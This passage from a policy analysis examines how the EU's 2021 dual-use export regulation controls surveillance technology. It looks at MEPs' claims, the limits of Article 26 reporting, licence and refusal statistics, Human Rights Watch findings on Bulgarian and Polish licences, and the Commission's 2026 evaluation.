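Ripa was right about cameras, but she overstated her case when she told the European Parliament that companies could still export analysis programs for identifying a regime's opponents. A program built to search intercepted calls or video archives for particular people can meet the definition, and some software for analysing intercepted communications is on the control list.

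Gregorová's statement of November 2020 is defensible if it means that the EU can control some biometric surveillance. Her promise of March 2021 goes too far, because a licensing authority must first accept that a product is specially designed for covert surveillance and then connect the sale with repression or serious violations. National law offers a partial remedy. Van Daalen and colleagues concluded that the Netherlands could use the stricter option in Article 5(3) for certain facial and emotion recognition tools. Those tools would still have to meet the definition.

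## Gregorová's assessment of the deal and the record since 2021

On the day the negotiators announced the deal, Gregorová called it "a win for global human rights", but she conceded in the European Parliament's press release that there was still no "level-playing field among EU countries". She expected the new provisions on autonomous controls, enforcement and coordination to help. That evening she told Stolton that she remained "slightly skeptical about the implementation" and that the agreement was a "leap of faith" for the Parliament. She promised to monitor how the rules were applied, together with civil society, and to reopen the topic if new problems emerged.

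In the March 2021 plenary debate, Gregorová told the European Parliament that the recast was "an important stepping stone" and not the final destination. She said the Commission would need "more resources and workforce" for its new tasks. She trusted Stéphane Chardon to do his job well, "but he cannot be alone", and she said companies were right to demand guidelines on time.

Most of these doubts were about how the governments and the Commission would apply the law, but Manuela Ripa thought the text itself was too weak. Gregorová discussed the file in a later EUobserver interview, *Markéta Gregorová, 30*, but did not assess how the rules were working. She said only that going straight into trilogues had been "definitely challenging" and a valuable experience.

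### Staff and guidelines

Gregorová ended her speech by asking Maroš Šefčovič what the Commission planned and how the Parliament could help it get the resources. According to the European Parliament's *Controle op de uitvoer, de overbrenging, de tussenhandel, de technische bijstand* (2021), he answered when the debate resumed that afternoon, saying that the Commission took the matter very seriously. He asked members for their "continuous interest and support" but did not promise any staff.

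It is hard to tell whether the Commission has since hired enough people. Its annual report on the licences of 2024, *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), counts 415 full-time posts administering the controls, but these are held by national officials who deal with all kinds of dual-use items. There is no figure for the Commission's own staff.

The delays suggest that she was right to worry. The guidelines for exporters took three years, and those on how to report licences took more than two. The first annual report to follow the reporting guidelines covered 2022 and appeared in January 2025, which Human Rights Watch notes was over a year later than the Commission had planned. A shortage of staff may explain part of the delay, but the Commission also had to agree both sets of guidelines with experts from the member states.

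### What Article 26 lets the public see

Gregorová's biggest promises were about transparency. She told the European Parliament that watchdogs, campaign groups and journalists had always been crucial in identifying problematic companies, and that "we now free their hands with the new transparency provisions". Her group, Greens/EFA, expected the public to learn the type of technology exported and the name of the recipient country. Bernd Lange similarly told the plenary that there would be yearly reports on what was exported and where.

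Article 26 requires the Commission to publish an annual report. For surveillance items, the report must include the number of applications "received by item", the member state concerned, the destinations and the decisions. The article leaves the method to guidelines from the Commission and the Council. These are the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines setting out the methodology for data gathering and processing* (2024), which the Commission published that January as a non-binding recommendation. According to the Commission's January 2025 report, as reproduced by EU Monitor, a group of national licensing officials chaired by the Commission prepared the guidelines, so licensing officials helped decide how much the public would learn about their own decisions.

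Under the guidelines, each state fills in four spreadsheets on surveillance items. They cover applications by type of product, applications by destination, the total number of licences granted, and the total number and value of refusals. None of them combines product and destination.

An invented example shows the effect. A member state receives eight applications, four for spyware and four for phone interception systems. Four of the eight are for Norland, where courts supervise the police, and the other four are for Sudland, where the government jails its critics. At least two quite different records fit those totals.

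| Applications | One possible record | Another possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware for Norland | 4 | 0 |
| Spyware for Sudland | 0 | 4 |
| Interception systems for Norland | 0 | 4 |
| Interception systems for Sudland | 4 | 0 |
| Total for spyware | 4 | 4 |
| Total for interception systems | 4 | 4 |
| Total for Norland | 4 | 4 |
| Total for Sudland | 4 | 4 |

The spreadsheets contain only the last four rows, which are identical in both columns, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone wanted to sell spyware to Sudland. If the state granted six licences and refused two, the reader cannot tell which two it refused. The annual report is even less detailed, because it combines all the states' decisions into a single EU total.

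Human Rights Watch argues that a plain reading of Article 26 requires the product, the exporting state and the destination to appear together. The wording leaves slight room for doubt, because separate lists would also give the number of applications by item and the destinations concerned. But separate lists defeat the purpose that Gregorová and Lange described to the plenary. Giving a single EU-wide total for decisions is harder to defend, because Article 26 calls for the decisions taken on "those applications", and the total cannot be linked to any of them.

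The Commission cites confidentiality. According to a footnote in the guidelines, a combined table "would very likely lead to significant violations of exporters confidentiality" or could undercut refusals. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies exported such items that the figures might reveal who they were. The concern about refusals is presumably that a competitor elsewhere in the EU could learn of a buyer whose order had been blocked and offer to supply it.

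Human Rights Watch replies that Article 26 does not require company or product names. It adds that member states must already consider commercial and security secrets when they send their data to the Commission, so the published figures should not contain any. It also argues that such figures are not confidential under EU statistics law, but this argument is weaker because that law also protects data that identify a company indirectly. If a country has only one spyware maker, an entry for the country's spyware licences identifies that company.

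Still, the Commission could have withheld only the entries that would expose a single company. SIPRI (2025) notes that the United Kingdom and Switzerland publish data detailed enough to identify licences for surveillance tools, and that the Swiss data also cover refusals. Neither country seems to consider the risk to exporters too great to publish such data.

### Licences and refusals

In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission. Nearly three quarters of them, 233, were for telecommunications interception systems. Another 46 were for software that analyses intercepted communications, and 18 were for intrusion software. The authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 granted and 20 refused in 2023.

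Refusals made up 4.2 per cent of decisions in 2024 and 5.7 per cent in 2023. Authorities refuse other dual-use exports even less often. In 2024 they reported 487 refusals against 18,549 individual licences, or about 2.6 per cent.

The figures below show the longer trend. Those for 2019 to 2022 are totals of the product categories in a SIPRI table, and those for 2023 and 2024 are the Commission's.

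| Year | Licences granted | Refusals | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 (applications) | 37 | 13% (of applications) |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 5.7% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4.2% |

On these numbers, authorities refused far more surveillance exports before the recast than they do now. However, the figures are not fully comparable across years, because the EU added two product categories to its control list during the period, the United Kingdom left, and not every state reports. Only 14 sent data for 2022. Some of the apparent growth in licences may just be better counting, although that would not explain the fall in refusals.

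Even a perfect data series would not show whether authorities had become more lenient. A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve nearly everything, or that the controls work and companies have stopped applying for destinations likely to be refused. The totals also omit the destinations and reasons for the 13 refusals, and they count a licence for a spare part the same as one for a national interception network. The Commission publishes the value of refused surveillance exports but not of approved ones, so the size of the trade remains unknown.

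The product categories are also uncertain. SIPRI suspects that some licences for intrusion software are for advanced security-testing tools. It also found at least 15 companies in the EU that supply digital forensics tools, yet states reported only two applications for such tools across 2021 and 2022. One explanation is that many of these tools don't meet the control list's technical thresholds.

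### What Human Rights Watch found

To get more detail than the totals gave, Human Rights Watch asked the licensing authorities of all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission. Seven states supplied the data. Eight authorities, two of them regional, replied that they had reported no surveillance exports in the past five years. Eleven of the other twelve requests were refused, and one went unanswered. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, were among the states that provided no data, so the findings leave out much of the trade.

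Two governments asked the Commission how to respond, and their refusals repeated its suggested wording almost verbatim. The Commission also declined to release the data, although the spreadsheets that Human Rights Watch obtained contain only numbers and country codes, with no company names or technical details.

The study, published in May 2026, focuses on two cases. Bulgaria supplied figures on licences granted rather than on applications, and these show that in 2022 it approved intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan. Poland happened to receive applications for only one type of product in 2023 and refused none, so Human Rights Watch could work out that it had licensed interception systems for Rwanda.

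Both destinations have poor records. Security researchers found that Azerbaijan had probably used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and activists in Armenia. Human Rights Watch says the Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

The Bulgarian economy minister replied that his country does not allow exports that contradict its human rights commitments and has "zero tolerance for abuses". His ministry would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy. Poland replied more specifically that several agencies had examined the risk that the buyer would use the goods to violate human rights, and that "no such risk was identified". The Polish ministry did not explain how the agencies reached that view, given Rwanda's record. They may have had good information about the buyer, but nobody outside the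 government can check.

A month later, the organisation published licensing records that a Bulgarian government commission had issued between 2018 and 2023. According to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria licensed surveillance exports to rights violators* (2026), the records name the exporter as Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO Group, and list 15 destinations, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The products include software for intercepting calls remotely and devices that imitate phone masts to capture nearby traffic. Human Rights Watch checked the documents' metadata and matched their export codes with codes the ministry had released. Circles did not respond to the organisation's questions.

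None of this proves that anyone misused a European product. The evidence of abuse in Azerbaijan and Rwanda concerns Pegasus, an Israeli product. The May study describes the licensed goods as exported, but Human Rights Watch acknowledged in June that a licence does not show whether the company shipped anything. Some of the Circles licences also date from before September 2021, so they are not evidence against the recast.

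The findings are stronger as evidence about licensing. Authorities are supposed to judge the risk of repression in advance, so they cannot wait for proof that a buyer has misused the same product. The weak point in these cases was the licensing decision, which Article 15 leaves largely to each government. The narrow definition does not explain them, because intrusion software and the main kinds of interception equipment have been on the control list for years, and officials in Sofia and Warsaw had the applications to review.

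When Human Rights Watch put the Bulgarian records to the Commission, the Commission replied that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions". Member states do grant the licences, so the organisation's complaint that the Commission has failed to act is more convincing on transparency than on licensing. The Commission helped to write the restrictive transparency guidelines and then defended them.

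The study also partly supports Gregorová's promise to watchdogs. Article 26 obliged governments to compile the data that Human Rights Watch requested. But the organisation needed more than a year of requests and appeals to see part of it, and its most detailed findings came from licensing records that the recast does not require anyone to publish.

### Differences between member states

Gregorová's remark about the missing level playing field has held up well. By October 2024, only five member states had adopted the stricter option in Article 5(3). The main concession the Parliament won was a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance items. As of September 2025, four years after it took effect, SIPRI knew of no case in which an authority had used it to demand a licence or a company had notified an authority under it, though such cases could have stayed confidential.

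National reporting is just as uneven. Sweden withholds some information even from the Commission, and another state refused to give Human Rights Watch data that its own ministry had published in some form online.

The coordination she hoped for has made more progress. According to the European Commission, national licensing and enforcement officials met six times in 2024 under a mechanism that the recast created. Reported infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. These figures cover all dual-use items, and the increases could reflect better detection or more offences.

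Two changes in 2025 brought common rules somewhat closer. In April, the governments amended their arms export criteria, which also guide decisions on surveillance items. According to SIPRI, a state should now refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the item would "facilitate" internal repression, not only if the buyer would use it to "commit" repression. The new word suits surveillance well, because police usually use an intercepted call to find someone, whom they then mistreat by other means. In September, the Commission for the first time added items to the EU control list that the international export control groups had not adopted. SIPRI sees this as a possible way to add new surveillance tools too. It is closer to the listing power that Gregorová described in 2021 than the Article 5(6) procedure, which the member states had not used by October 2024.

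### The 2026 evaluation

Article 26(4) requires the Commission to evaluate the regulation, and in June 2026 the Commission announced that the evaluation had begun. It should identify shortcomings and draw lessons for improving the system, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). After the Human Rights Watch study, a spokesperson had told the press that the Commission "attaches great importance" to surveillance items and that export controls need periodic revision, according to Quartz (2026).

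A twelve-week public consultation opened in July and closed on 15 October. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) summarises the Commission's view that changes may be needed to meet new security threats while reducing the burden on businesses. Separate surveys for business, research and academia ran until 11 September, according to the Maltese government body NCC-MITA.

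Human rights are only one of several subjects of the review. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, lists respect for fundamental rights among the objectives the Commission will test, along with a level playing field for exporters, competitiveness and innovation. *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, mentions competitiveness and administrative burden but not human rights. A review that starts from the cost to companies could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

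Human Rights Watch wants governments to report every application with the exporter's name, the end user, the destination, the value, the decision and the reason for it. This goes well beyond Article 26, and publishing names would add to the Commission's concern about confidentiality. A table combining products with destinations would be a smaller step and would not need a new law. The Commission and the Council could revise the January 2024 guidelines without waiting for the evaluation. The Commission must report the evaluation's main findings to the Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee.
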